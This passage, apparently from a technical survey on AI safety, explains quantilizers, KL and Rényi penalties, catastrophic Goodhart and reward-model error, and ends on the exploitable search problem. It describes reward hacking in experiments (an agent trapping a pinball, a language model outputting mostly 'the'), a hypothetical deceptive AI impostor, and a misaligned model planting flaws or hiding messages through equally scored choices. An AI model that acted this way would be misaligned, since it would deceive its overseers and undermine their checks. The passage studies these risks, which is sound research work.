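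Vanessa Kosoy's quantilal control offers a compromise for systems that act over many steps. It applies to finite Markov decision processes, which are models with a finite set of states and known probabilities that each action will lead from one state to another. Every state has a known reward and an unknown, non-negative penalty. A reference policy takes the place of the base distribution, and the developers assume that its average penalty is at most some number η. Each policy π spends a certain share of its time in each state s, written Z_π(s), where later steps may count for less. With σ for the reference policy, quantilal control picks the policy that maximises

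average reward − η · max over s of Z_π(s)/Z_σ(s).

The density ratio in this formula compares the time spent in each state, so it does not compound over steps. If the reference policy spends 0.1 per cent of its time in some state, a policy with a maximum ratio of 10 spends at most 1 per cent of its time there, even over thousands of steps. Kosoy proves that when each step counts for a fixed fraction of the previous one, the best policy depends only on the current state and can be found in time polynomial in the size of the model, so in this sense the problem is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation.

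The protection from quantilal control depends on what the states record. In the trading example, if a state contains only the latest trade, the largest ratio is 2 and quantilal control would accept the dangerous sequence. If a state contains the whole record, the dangerous program is a state that the reference policy almost never reaches, and the formula heavily penalises reaching it. But a million trades have 2^1,000,000 possible records, too many for any algorithm to list. Developers would therefore have to guess which parts of the history matter for harm, even though the reason for using a quantilizer is to guard against harms they have not thought of.

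### When the hidden part of value can be positive

The cost theorem assumes that whatever the proxy reward leaves out can only make an output worse. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) studies what happens without this assumption. It defines a robust reward problem, in which the true value of an action is the sum of a known part U, which is the proxy reward, and a hidden part I. The system also has demonstrations by people, and their distribution serves as the base distribution. The demonstrations are k-adequate if the average of I over them is at least −k. In other words, a teacher who forgets to put something into the reward must still show it in the demonstrations.

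The goal is to find the policy with the best guaranteed value, which is its average true value under the worst hidden part that fits the demonstrations. The best policy depends on which values the hidden part, I, can take.

| Possible values of the hidden part | Policy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Never positive, no lower limit | A quantilizer, for some q | Quantilizer's average U, minus k/q |
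| At most c, no lower limit | A quantilizer, for some q | Quantilizer's average U, minus k/q, minus (1/q − 1)·c |
| At least −c, no upper limit | Plain optimisation or plain imitation, whichever guarantees more | Highest U minus c, or the demonstrators' average U minus k |
| No limit either way | Plain imitation | Demonstrators' average U, minus k |

In the example, the hidden part might be zero for sound programs and minus a million points for flawed ones. The demonstrations are then k-adequate for k = 1, and a quantilizer with q = 0.001 could lose up to 1,000 points on average to the hidden flaw. The quantilizer has a better guarantee than imitation only if selection raises the average proxy reward by more than 999 points. Otherwise, a larger q, or q = 1, would be better.

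The extra loss in the second row arises because selection can discard actions with hidden benefits. Suppose half of the demonstrated actions have a hidden value of +100 and the other half −100. These cancel out for the demonstrators, so k = 0. But a 0.5-quantilizer might select only the bad half and lose 100 points each time, which is the loss the formula gives. MIRI lists this among the weaknesses of ordinary quantilizers, which do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value.

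If hidden harm is limited but hidden benefit is not, a quantilizer is never the best choice. All the hidden benefit might lie in the outputs it excludes, while every output it keeps might carry the maximum hidden harm. It would then lose as much as a plain optimiser while getting a lower proxy reward. If neither is limited, any departure from the demonstrations can be ruinous. An action the policy takes more often than the demonstrators did could carry an enormous hidden harm, which for them was offset by an enormous hidden benefit from an action the policy takes less often.

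A program that does one narrow job probably has few hidden benefits, so the first row is a reasonable model for the coding system. An autonomous agent whose actions affect many people over many years is closer to the last row, where imitation is the best choice under the theory.

Carey also shows that a common way of combining optimisation with imitation gives no guarantee when hidden harm is unbounded. A system that picks the action with the best weighted sum of proxy reward and resemblance to the demonstrations still puts all its probability on that one action. If the range of actions is continuous, that action has a base probability of zero, and its hidden harm can be arbitrarily large.

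### Three games with the wrong score

To test these ideas, Carey changed three standard simulated tasks so that the system received a proxy reward that differed from the true reward. In Mountain Car, a car between two hills should reach the finish line quickly, but its proxy reward was its distance to the right at each step. In Hopper, a simulated robot should keep going and move forward, but its proxy reward was how far it leaned forward at the ankle. In Video Pinball, the proxy reward was the game's score, and the true reward was that score minus a penalty for keeping the ball trapped between two bumpers, a known trick for collecting points indefinitely.

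The demonstrations were recordings of people playing the games, with 901 attempts for Mountain Car, 3,835 for Hopper and 380 for Video Pinball. To build each quantilizer, Carey ranked the attempts by proxy reward and trained a neural network to imitate only the top fraction q, with q between 0.5 and 0.01. Carey compared the quantilizers with a network that imitated all the attempts and a reinforcement learning agent that maximised the proxy reward.

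The reinforcement learning agents scored highly on the proxy reward and poorly on the true one in all three games. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers beat these agents in all three games, but only the quantilizer with q = 0.01 in Hopper was substantially better than imitation. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers were somewhat worse than imitation. The claim in the paper's abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks therefore overstates the results.

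The pattern also differs from the theory. Quantilization worked best in Hopper, but the quantilizer has a guarantee only in Video Pinball, the only one of the three games in which the hidden part is never positive. Carey suggests that error may have come from the systems seeing only a sample of the demonstrators' behaviour and from the networks only approximating a true quantilizer. The sample shrinks quickly as q falls. The top 1 per cent of attempts is about 38 in Hopper but only four in Video Pinball.

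These experiments measure average performance under a proxy reward whose error affects nearly every game, so they do not test the bound p/q for a one-in-a-million event.

### Where would a safe base distribution come from?

A quantilizer is only as safe as its base distribution. Nobody knows how to write down a distribution of safe actions for a complicated task, so the usual suggestion is to learn one from human behaviour.

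In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn considers asking a language model trained on human text how a good person would accomplish a task, and then quantilizing the answers. Jermyn doubts that this helps much. A single answer is about as safe as a random good person's plan, but no more capable. Selecting from many answers favours plans that are unlikely under the base distribution, and some of these may come from something other than a good person. For example, the model might play a deceptive AI pretending to be a brilliant and well-meaning biologist. A very capable impostor would tend to score well, so selection could make such answers close to 1/q times as likely.

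According to a reply to the post, this misses the purpose of quantilizers, which is to be safer than systems that don't start from human behaviour at all. If the training data are safe and the task needs only mild selection, the quantilizer keeps most of that safety. Unsafe training data are, on this view, a bigger problem than the extra risk from selection. This is a concession to Jermyn's main point, since selection cannot make an unsafe base distribution safe.

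Taylor has also described a version called targeted impact, which would require low impact only within a specified domain. MIRI presents it as a way to get more of the benefits of maximisation without a proportional rise in cost. Jermyn could not see where the improvement comes from, because the algorithm appears to be unchanged.

Another difficulty is that a very accurate model of people might predict a single action with near certainty. The quantilizer would then have almost nothing to choose from and would just imitate people. One reply is that people could have followed many other plans but happened not to think of them, so the base distribution could describe the ideas a person might start from. The designer then has to decide how widely those ideas should vary, and the guarantee depends on that choice.

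An older objection to satisficing in general is that a system that only needs a good enough result might get one by building a second system that maximises. MIRI replies that a quantilizer can avoid this if its base distribution assigns very low probability to handing the task to a maximiser. This reply is weaker for a coding system, since programmers routinely write and run optimisers.

### A maximiser with ten bits of choice

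Some critics see little difference between a quantilizer and a maximiser that can output only a few bits. With 10 bits, a perfect optimiser can pick any one of 1,024 draws from a fixed list of random draws from the base distribution, and the best of these will usually be about as good as a typical draw from the top 0.1 per cent. In general, a q-quantilizer is about as powerful as an optimiser with log₂(1/q) bits of choice, plus a constant. Critics add that researchers had already considered restricting a powerful AI's outputs as a way to control it and found this unsatisfactory, so they expect quantilizers to fail too.

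The comparison is apt, but it doesn't undermine the bound. An optimiser that picks one of 1,024 random draws is doing best-of-1,024 sampling, which can make a rare disaster at most 1,024 times as likely. The argument is more worrying when the optimiser can use its few bits to describe any strategy directly, because a short description such as "run this program" might then be enough to cause a disaster. This worry applies to quantilizers only if the base distribution gives short descriptions a high probability, as a distribution over random computer programs would. A strategy with a short description can still be extremely rare in a distribution of human actions.

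The comparison does show how much computation quantilization takes. Jermyn notes that a quantilizer needs about 1/q samples to gain log(1/q) bits of optimisation. Each extra bit doubles the number of samples, so 20 bits take about a million samples per request. Jermyn therefore expects developers to get more capability for their money from larger models and longer training.

### When harm and score rise together

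Stuart Armstrong raises a different problem, that high-scoring actions may be harmful because they score highly. In the favourable case, actions with moderately high scores do little hidden harm, and only those with extreme scores are dangerous. A quantilizer then works well if q suits the shape of the distribution, since too large a q selects mostly mediocre actions and too small a q selects almost only harmful ones. If every high-scoring action does serious hidden harm, quantilization fails whatever q the developers choose, because the proxy reward itself is a bad guide.

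The bound p/q holds even if every flawed program is in the top fraction, so it already allows for this correlation. The objection is therefore about usefulness. A developer who picks q by watching the proxy reward cannot tell where the harmful region begins.

Armstrong suggests choosing at random among actions whose proxy reward is within a set percentage of the maximum. This avoids mediocre actions, but very few actions may come that close to the maximum, so the method loses the cap of 1/q and is more likely to leave only harmful actions to choose from. He also suggests arranging the task so that a safe, high-scoring plan is certain to exist. The developers could, for example, ask for a single paperclip, give no reward for more, and supply the steel and the tools. Many similar safe plans would probably exist too, so a random choice among the high-scoring plans would have a good chance of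 finding one. This relies on people being able to foresee a safe plan, which is easier for making a paperclip than for curing cancer.

Extra knowledge about the errors can change which policy is best. A quantilizer guards against the worst harm function with a given average under the base distribution. If developers have reason to think the proxy reward becomes unreliable faster near the top than in that worst case, it can be better to exclude the very highest scores and sample from a band just below them. But a rule that works in one such case can fail in another, for example if the flaws are scattered between the 99.8th and 99.9th percentiles.

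### Quantilization and language models

LessWrong's reference entry *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. It is easy to draw a pool of outputs and sample from its best members, but developers would often prefer a model that behaves like a quantilizer without 1,000 draws per request. In a comment on Forethought's newsletter, a co-author of a proposal for risk-averse AI systems says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

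Training a second model to imitate the top fraction of many sampled outputs, as Carey did with recorded games, would remove the need for repeated sampling but lose the guarantee. The bound p/q applies only to the selected outputs, which the second model merely approximates.

Recent work on language models has tried methods closely related to quantilization. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* studies soft best-of-n, which chooses from a pool at random but favours higher scores, and looks for the strength of selection at which the true reward peaks. In one test, the proxy reward was wrong for only the top 5 per cent of 60,000 responses. From pools of about 50 upwards, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen strength gave about 10 per cent more reward than ordinary best-of-n. In a more realistic test, the researchers drew 12,600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a small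 open model, Pythia 1.4B. They treated one reward model's scores as the truth and trained weaker models to predict its preferences. When reward hacking appeared, soft best-of-n could still reach the peak reward without the later decline.

These results are about averages and depend on having a true reward to measure against. Soft best-of-n also lacks the fixed cap from choosing evenly among the top k. If one output scores far above the rest of the pool, it can receive nearly all the probability, which makes the worst case as bad as for ordinary best-of-n.

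*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) keeps best-of-N selection but first subtracts a penalty from each response's proxy reward. The penalty is small for responses typical of the base model and large for unusual ones. If it is large enough wherever the proxy reward is too high, the adjusted score never exceeds the true reward, and outputs that merely look good lose their advantage. This could reduce the risk from strange outputs well below the worst case for best-of-N. But it depends on harmful outputs looking unusual. A record-wiping flaw in an otherwise ordinary program might receive almost no penalty, and the only remaining limit would be that best-of-N can multiply an output's probability by at most N.

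## Why a KL penalty fails when reward errors are heavy-tailed

Few developers train models as quantilizers. The usual safeguard during training is a penalty on KL divergence. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and developers train a reward model to predict those judgements, then train the language model to score highly on it. This last stage maximises the average proxy reward (the reward model's score) minus β times the KL divergence from the base model (the language model before this stage). Some developers adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a target. The reward model learned from text much like the base model's output, so developers hope its scores will be accurate for a policy that stays close to the base model.

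A KL budget of a few nats can let a rare disaster's probability rise to nearly one half. The penalty might still protect average quality, which is its main purpose, but Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* when it fails at this too. They treat the proxy reward U of an output as the sum of its true utility V and an error X. Whether the penalty works depends largely on how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows.

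### Light and heavy tails

Errors have a light tail if the chance that an error exceeds x falls at least exponentially fast as x grows. The normal distribution has a light tail, and the chance of an error more than 10 standard deviations above its mean is less than 10⁻²³.

Reward errors are heavy-tailed if the chance of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Formally, e^(tx) times that chance grows without limit for every t above zero. For example, suppose every error is at least 1 and the chance of an error above x is x⁻². Then one error in 100 exceeds 10, and one in a million exceeds 1,000.

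A reward model whose inputs have limited length has a maximum score, so strictly speaking its errors cannot be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues count errors as effectively heavy-tailed if they get large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution fits them well over their range.

### A large reward for almost no divergence

Take the t⁻² errors, and suppose a policy gives a total probability of 0.001 to outputs whose error exceeds a million. It leaves the relative probabilities within this group, and among all other outputs, as they were. The base model produces such outputs with probability 10⁻¹², so each becomes a billion times as likely. The KL divergence is

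0.001 · ln(10⁹) + 0.999 · ln(0.999) ≈ 0.0207 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.02 nats.

The mean proxy reward rises by at least about 1,000, because one output in a thousand now has an error above a million.

With standard normal errors, shifting the whole distribution by m raises the mean by m with the smallest possible KL divergence, m²/2 nats. The same 0.02 nats can therefore raise the mean by at most about 0.2.

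A policy needs even less KL divergence to raise the mean proxy reward if it favours rarer outputs with larger errors. In each row of the table, the policy raises the mean proxy reward by at least about 1,000. The last column gives the highest risk of the record-wiping flaw that any policy with the same divergence could have, when the base rate p is 10⁻⁶.

| Errors favoured by the policy | Their total probability | KL divergence in nats | Most that normal errors could add to the mean | Highest possible risk of the flaw |
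|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10⁶ | 10⁻³ | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.003 |
| Above 10⁹ | 10⁻⁶ | 0.00003 | 0.007 | 0.000015 |
| Above 10¹² | 10⁻⁹ | 0.00000003 | 0.0003 | 0.0000013 |

The policy in the last row behaves like the base model for nearly all purposes, since all but one in a billion of its outputs follow the old distribution. Developers would see the average score rise by a thousand points, but users would notice no improvement. The flaw would also put users in hardly any extra danger, because a divergence this small can only slightly raise the probability of anything with a base rate of 10⁻⁶.

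### Utility no better than the base model's

Kwa and colleagues prove that this works for every heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean. For any target M and any ε > 0, some policy has a mean proxy reward above M and a KL divergence below ε. As in the table, the proof assigns a total probability of c/t to outputs with proxy reward above a threshold t, then lets t grow. The mean rises by at least about c, while the KL divergence is roughly (c/t) log(1/p), where p is the original probability of those outputs. For a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence goes to zero.

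The result applies to language models because adding a token to a text has only one possible outcome and the reward depends only on the finished text. The result requires no assumption about how errors relate to utility.

By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that a limited KL divergence allows only a limited change in the mean of a light-tailed quantity, and that this change shrinks to zero as the divergence does. If true utility is light-tailed but errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed, there are therefore policies with arbitrarily high mean proxy reward whose mean utility approaches the base model's.

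They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means that optimisation leaves true utility no better than the base model's, not that the policy produces outputs in the catastrophe set. A coding model that learned nothing useful from optimisation would qualify even if it never wiped a record.

The penalty does work if utility and error are independent, both are light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit. The optimal policy weights each output by exp(U/β), which equals exp(V/β) times exp(X/β). Because V and X are independent, the second factor does not affect the distribution of utility, so the policy selects for utility as if the scores had no error. Suppose V and X are normal with standard deviations of 2 and 1. At β = 1, the optimal policy raises mean utility by 4 and mean error by 1, with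 a KL divergence of 2.5 nats. As β falls towards zero, mean utility grows without limit.

This argument requires exp(X/β) to have a finite average. Normally distributed errors meet this condition for every β, but if errors have an exactly exponential tail, no optimal policy exists once β is small enough. For heavy-tailed errors, the average is infinite at any β, and whatever policy training reaches, there is another with a better penalised score.

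### When selection rewards only the errors

To see whether the problem is specific to KL divergence, Kwa and colleagues also consider a form of optimisation that keeps only outputs with a proxy reward above a threshold, then raises the threshold. This is a quantilizer with q shrinking towards zero.

Mean utility among the selected outputs falls back to the base model's if errors and utility are independent, errors have a slightly stronger version of a heavy tail, and the tail of utility is lighter than that of errors by more than a factor of t. When a sum of two quantities is extremely high, the one with the heavier tail usually accounts for nearly all of it, so a very high score provides almost no information about utility.

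With the t⁻² errors and standard normal utility, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 raises mean utility by only about 0.06, compared with about 2.4 if the errors were standard normal. The heavy tail therefore removes most of the benefit of quantilization, but it doesn't change the bound p/q on the risk of a rare disaster.

If the errors are independent of utility and their tails fall faster than any exponential, raising the threshold increases mean utility without limit. Without independence, this can fail even if the proxy is right on average. In a counterexample from the paper, utility is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 when utility lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every level of utility, yet the highest scores come almost entirely from mediocre outputs with large positive errors. The paper gives the limit of mean utility as 0. Direct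 calculation gives 1, because outputs near the upper end of the noisy range need smaller errors to pass the threshold. Either way, raising the threshold eventually stops increasing mean utility.

### Would training find these policies?

The theorems show that bad policies with high penalised scores exist. Kwa and colleagues note that these are only one family of high-scoring policies, and that the result of a real run depends on how training proceeds. They think it is more likely that reward and divergence both grow, and utility might then grow too.

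They expect worse results if developers hold the divergence at a fixed target. Suppose a system can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits an error, and how large the exploited errors are. With the t⁻² errors and an exploit in one answer per thousand, moving from errors above one million to errors above two million increases the divergence by 0.0014 nats and the average reward by at least 1,000 points. Better answers could never raise the reward that much for the same increase in divergence. Once the divergence reaches its target, the system therefore gets a higher reward by sacrificing quality to keep its exploits.

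Limiting the reward can help if developers cap the score of each output, because no single output can then dominate the average, and the density ratio has a maximum again. If they instead apply a levelling-off function to the average reward, a policy can get nearly the highest value from a few extreme outputs and then improve its objective by moving back towards the base model.

Capping individual scores can introduce new errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits really are heavy-tailed. If its rewards were capped, the agent would have no incentive to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one.

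The KL penalty used in real training also differs from the one in these theorems. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) points out that developers estimate the divergence from samples and clip the estimate, which adds error. The reward model may also become less reliable as the policy moves away from the data used to train the reward model.

### How heavy are the tails of real reward models?

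Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's texts looked roughly normal, but Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

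They also searched directly for high-scoring token sequences, using an existing method for attacking chat models. The best sequence scored only about 2.2, and its probability under Llama was about e^(−1,340). A policy that used it for 1 per cent of its answers would have a KL divergence from Llama of more than 13 nats and raise the mean score by less than 0.03, which is a much worse trade-off than the one in the table.

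This is decent evidence against heavy tails in these two models, but it does not rule out errors too rare to appear in the samples. If one program in a million had an enormous score, a sample of 16,000 would contain none of them 98 per cent of the time. The targeted search could have found one, but it covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Light-tailed scores also do not strictly prove that the errors are light-tailed, since large errors could cancel against large utilities.

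Gao and colleagues had earlier found that true performance falls when training optimises a small reward model too far, which one might not expect if errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors and utility are probably not independent, because outputs that the reward model scores too highly may tend to be bad in other ways. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked so far.

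### Two experiments with artificial heavy tails

In a synthetic test of best-of-N, Kwa and colleagues drew utility and error from separate distributions and chose the candidate with the highest sum. They varied N from 1 to 65,536, with 100 trials for each N. Utility had a standard deviation of 2 and error a standard deviation of 1, except for one error distribution with infinite variance.

With normal errors, utility rose steadily with N. With lognormal or Student t errors, which are heavy-tailed, utility rose and then fell. The decline began between about N = 100 and N = 1,000 in five of these six combinations, and near the top of the range in the sixth. With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its mean is infinite, selection hardly helped at any N.

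Best-of-1,000 could thus already be past the point where more search helps. The cap on the risk from a rare flaw would still hold.

The other experiment used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train the small language model Pythia 1B. The proxy reward was a reward model's score, which stood in for the true utility, plus a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. A controller adjusted the KL penalty to keep the divergence near 0.5 nats. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more often than normal. Later, its answers were mostly "the", and the proxy reward passed one billion.

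The experiment shows that ordinary training can find such an exploit despite the controller. It does not show how often this happens with real reward models, because the researchers designed the error themselves and did not clip the rewards. They note that clipping would have prevented the result.

### Penalties that charge more for extreme ratios

Rényi penalties of higher order penalise extreme density ratios more heavily than a KL penalty does. Zhang and colleagues study them for rewards with sub-Weibull tails, meaning that the chance of a reward exceeding t is at most 2·exp(−(t/K)^θ) for some scale K. Setting θ = 2 gives a tail like that of a normal distribution, θ = 1 gives an exponential tail, and θ below 1 allows heavy tails.

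They prove that at any fixed Rényi budget of order α above 1, the mean proxy reward can rise by only a finite amount. The optimal policy drops every output with a score r below some threshold t and multiplies the probability of each remaining output by (r − t)^(1/(α−1)). At α = 2, these weights grow in proportion to the excess score, whereas the KL-optimal weights grow exponentially with the score. As α tends to infinity, the weights become equal and the policy becomes a quantilizer.

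Best-of-N has limited Rényi divergence at every order, so Zhang and colleagues can also bound its mean proxy reward, which grows at most on the order of (ln N)^(1/θ). At N = 1,000, this expression is about 2.6 for θ = 2 and about 48 for θ = 0.5. They conclude that best-of-N avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart for sub-Weibull rewards.

This theorem does not cover the t⁻² errors, or the lognormal, Student t and Lévy errors in the synthetic experiment, because their tails are heavier than any sub-Weibull tail. Best-of-N still limits t⁻² errors. The largest of 1,000 sampled errors is about 56 on average, while a KL budget of 0.02 nats allows a mean error above 1,000.

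Limiting the proxy reward also does not guarantee higher utility. The threshold result of Kwa and colleagues implies that very strong selection can bring mean utility back to the base model's level even when errors have a sub-Weibull tail with θ below 1. In that case, best-of-N avoids runaway scores, but the extra search does not improve mean utility.

Zhang and colleagues tested the penalties by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with one reward model and evaluating it with a stronger one. They made the training rewards heavy-tailed by raising their size to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping their sign, which preserves the ranking of answers. The stronger reward model's scores rose and then collapsed under the KL penalty as the policy moved away from its starting point, but they generally rose and levelled off under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10.

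They found a similar pattern when they trained a model to attack a reward model with meaningless token sequences. This test is more realistic because the extreme scores came from weaknesses in the reward model itself.

Both experiments used the same penalty coefficient, β = 1, for every order, which made the penalty larger at higher orders. Part of the stability may therefore come from the larger penalty. The stronger reward model is also only a substitute for human judgement.

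### A chi-squared penalty on visited states

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a guarantee about true reward, which is what the bounds on proxy reward lack. They assume only that proxy and true rewards have a correlation r above zero under the base policy. If G is the gain in average proxy reward, measured in its standard deviations under the base policy, then the gain in true reward, measured in the same way, is at least

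(G − √((1 − r²)·χ²)) / r.

The proof splits the standardised proxy into r times the true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it. The remainder has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), so a policy with chi-squared divergence χ² can raise the remainder's mean by at most √((1 − r²)·χ²). Any further gain in the proxy must come from the true reward.

The guarantee is useful only for mild optimisation. Suppose the correlation r is 0.9 and scores are normal. Best-of-10 gains about 1.5 standard deviations of proxy reward, which guarantees a gain of about 0.7 in true reward. By N = 60 the guarantee is gone, and at N = 1,000 a guarantee would require a correlation of about 0.99. True reward may well keep rising beyond these points, but the correlation alone does not ensure it. The theorem also assumes finite variances, which t⁻² errors just fail to have.

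For systems that act over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. Standard KL penalties compare only the choice of action in each state. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy that usually gives slightly less insulin than the base policy stays close to it under the standard penalty, but the small differences accumulate and the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. Kosoy's quantilal control compares visited states for a similar reason.

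The table compares the penalties in five settings by median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher numbers are better.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on visited states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
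| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Robot watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| RLHF for a language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Training without a penalty produced a worse policy than the base policy every time. Much of the improvement over the usual penalty came from comparing the states that the policies visit. In insulin dosing, a KL penalty on visited states and actions scored −48.9, nearly as well as chi-squared. For the language model, where this comparison is equivalent to the usual one, the gap between KL and chi-squared was smaller than the variation between KL runs.

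Choosing the best penalty strength required the true reward, which developers normally don't have. The system also used a neural network to estimate the divergence over visited states, so the exact guarantee does not apply to these runs.

The theorem concerns averages, and a rare disaster can make its central assumption fail. Suppose a flawed program loses a million points of true reward, and the proxy exactly matches the rest of the true reward, which has a standard deviation of 1. If the probability that a program is flawed is p = 10⁻⁶, the flaw gives the true reward a standard deviation of about 1,000 and reduces its correlation with the proxy to about 0.001. But 99 per cent of samples of 10,000 programs would contain no flawed program, and in those samples the developers would measure a correlation of exactly 1.

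### Low average error and a ruinous policy

A rare disaster can happen without heavy tails. Suppose one in a million programs from the base distribution is flawed, and a reward model scores every sound program correctly but gives every flawed program the highest score instead of the lowest. Its average error on the base distribution is one millionth of the reward range, yet a policy that simply maximises the score produces only flawed programs.

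Lukas calls this an error-regret mismatch in a post about a 2025 conference paper written with Leon Lang, Joar Skalse and others. Regret is how far a policy's true reward falls short of the best policy's, measured here on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper calls a training distribution safe if every reward model with an average error below ε leads to a policy with regret below a chosen limit.

In a finite problem, any distribution that covers every possible action is safe if ε is small enough. But the required ε shrinks in proportion to the probability of the rarest action. For a language model, many answers are so rare that no developer could make ε small enough.

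More varied training data may not solve the problem. Suppose harmful answers come in 100 distinct styles, such as replacing every space with a cat emoji. At least one style must make up no more than 1 per cent of the training data, however developers choose that data. If they accept an average error of 1 per cent, a reward model could be completely wrong about that style and still meet their standard.

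The paper proves that RLHF with a KL penalty can still end in high regret if, for each prompt, the base model assigns low enough probability to some bad answer. For example, the coin-tossing policy described earlier, which writes flawed programs almost half the time, is optimal at β = 0.1 if all sound programs score the same and flawed ones score only about 1.4 points higher.

Catastrophic Goodhart requires unlimited or extremely large errors and leaves average utility unchanged. But a modest, bounded error is enough to make a rare disaster common if it inflates the reward for the outputs that cause the disaster. Tests showing that a reward model is light-tailed therefore do not protect against such disasters.

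The paper's results are for the worst case. They show that a harmful reward model could pass a test of average error, but not how likely training is to produce one.

### Optimisation without any limit

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask what happens when optimisation pressure grows without limit. They call a proxy "catastrophic", in a stricter sense of the word, if every possible optimiser, starting from any distribution that covers all states of the world, eventually drives expected human value to its lowest possible level.

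In the simplest model, the world has finitely many states, each with a value between 0 and 1, and developers limit the share of states on which proxy and human values disagree. If people give no state a value of 1, a proxy that disagrees with them on only one state can still be catastrophic, because it can give the worst state a value of 1. In a railway example with two switches, the proxy is right about three of the four settings but gives the highest value to the fourth, which causes a crash.

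Perfect states provide some protection. If 100,000 programs in a million are perfect, and people assign at least three different values overall, a catastrophic proxy must be wrong about at least 100,001 programs. This protection is limited, because a proxy could give one flawed program the same top score as the perfect ones. That proxy would not count as catastrophic, since some optimisers would choose a perfect program, but an optimiser that always chose the flawed one would still cause the disaster.

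When states vary continuously, a catastrophic proxy can pass any test that lets its values differ from the true values by more than a small tolerance on a small share of states. The proof constructs such a proxy by adding a very narrow spike to the true values at the worst state. A random test is unlikely to sample the spike, but an unlimited optimiser will find it.

Even a proxy that includes everything people care about can fail if it weighs those things differently than people do. Cross and colleagues describe a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but might sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve as many meals as possible. Their theorem covers outcomes where nothing can improve without something else getting worse. If any such outcome has a value to people at or below some level, a proxy exists that drives expected value down to that level.

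These results concern expected value in the limit and show only that catastrophic proxies exist. Cross and colleagues say the spike in their proof is not natural and that estimating its likelihood would require assumptions about what training tends to produce. They suggest quantilizers as one possible way to avoid the limit. A quantilizer's p/q bound would hold regardless of the spike's height.

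## When the optimiser itself chooses the harmful solution among equals

The bound p/q on a quantilizer's risk gives little protection when the model that writes the programs plants the flaw itself. Even if the proxy reward is accurate about everything it measures, the model can pursue its own objective by choosing among equally correct solutions.

Pfau and Irving call this the exploitable search problem in *Unexploitable search*. The free parameters of a task are the choices among outputs that the proxy reward scores equally, such as which library a program uses or how it names its variables. A misaligned model could use these choices to leave openings for later attacks or to hide messages that help it misbehave later. *How to safely use an optimizer* describes the same danger for a powerful optimiser that people can only query from outside. The optimiser returns a very good solution, but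 it may also have picked that solution for another purpose.

Pfau and Irving also describe an AI adviser whose research advice is sound as far as it goes but never mentions what the researchers have overlooked. A commenter objects that this is ordinary underperformance. A judge who compared the advice with a version that pointed out the oversight would score that version higher, so training could remove the habit. The commenter's central case is an output that does well on every check but also contains something subtly harmful, such as a security vulnerability. One author replies that research advice can still be a problem if the harm is easy for the model to find but very hard to explain to a person, or if it builds up over several steps that no judge sees together.

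### A secret reward and a covert channel

Pfau and Irving formalise the problem with a model that writes an output y for each request x and receives a proxy reward R(x, y) between 0 and 1. No efficient model finds the best output every time, so they require the misaligned model's average reward to stay within some small ε of a near-optimal model's. Within that limit, the misaligned model may have either of two goals.

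One goal is to maximise a secret second reward S. In the coding example, S could be 1 for a program with the record-wiping flaw and 0 for any other. The other goal is to send extra bits z, unrelated to the request, by encoding them in the model's choice of y so that a reader who knows the encoding can recover them. The channel capacity is the most information the model can send this way. With 1,024 equally good programs to choose from, it can send up to 10 bits per program.

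Developers care mostly about the secret reward, but a guarantee about S has to refer to an objective that nobody has seen. The information-based definition avoids this problem. Pfau and Irving argue that blocking the channel would roughly block the secret reward too, because a model that can steer its outputs towards any objective can also send a message through its choice of objective.

Suppose the model has one of 1,024 possible secret objectives, specified by z, and each objective is served by a different program. If the output carries no information about z, the model picks the right program once in 1,024 times. If the output can carry one bit about z on average, the data-processing inequality behind the KL bound limits the success rate to about 16 per cent.

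The argument has a gap, which may explain the word "roughly". A model that puts the same flaw in every program conveys no information through its choices, yet it does harm every time. Limiting the channel's capacity prevents this only if the method also stops the model from making the same choice every time. Choosing between a flawed and a sound program also takes only one bit, so the capacity would have to be close to zero to prevent that choice. Harms that need many coordinated choices are much easier to block.

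### Choosing at random among equals

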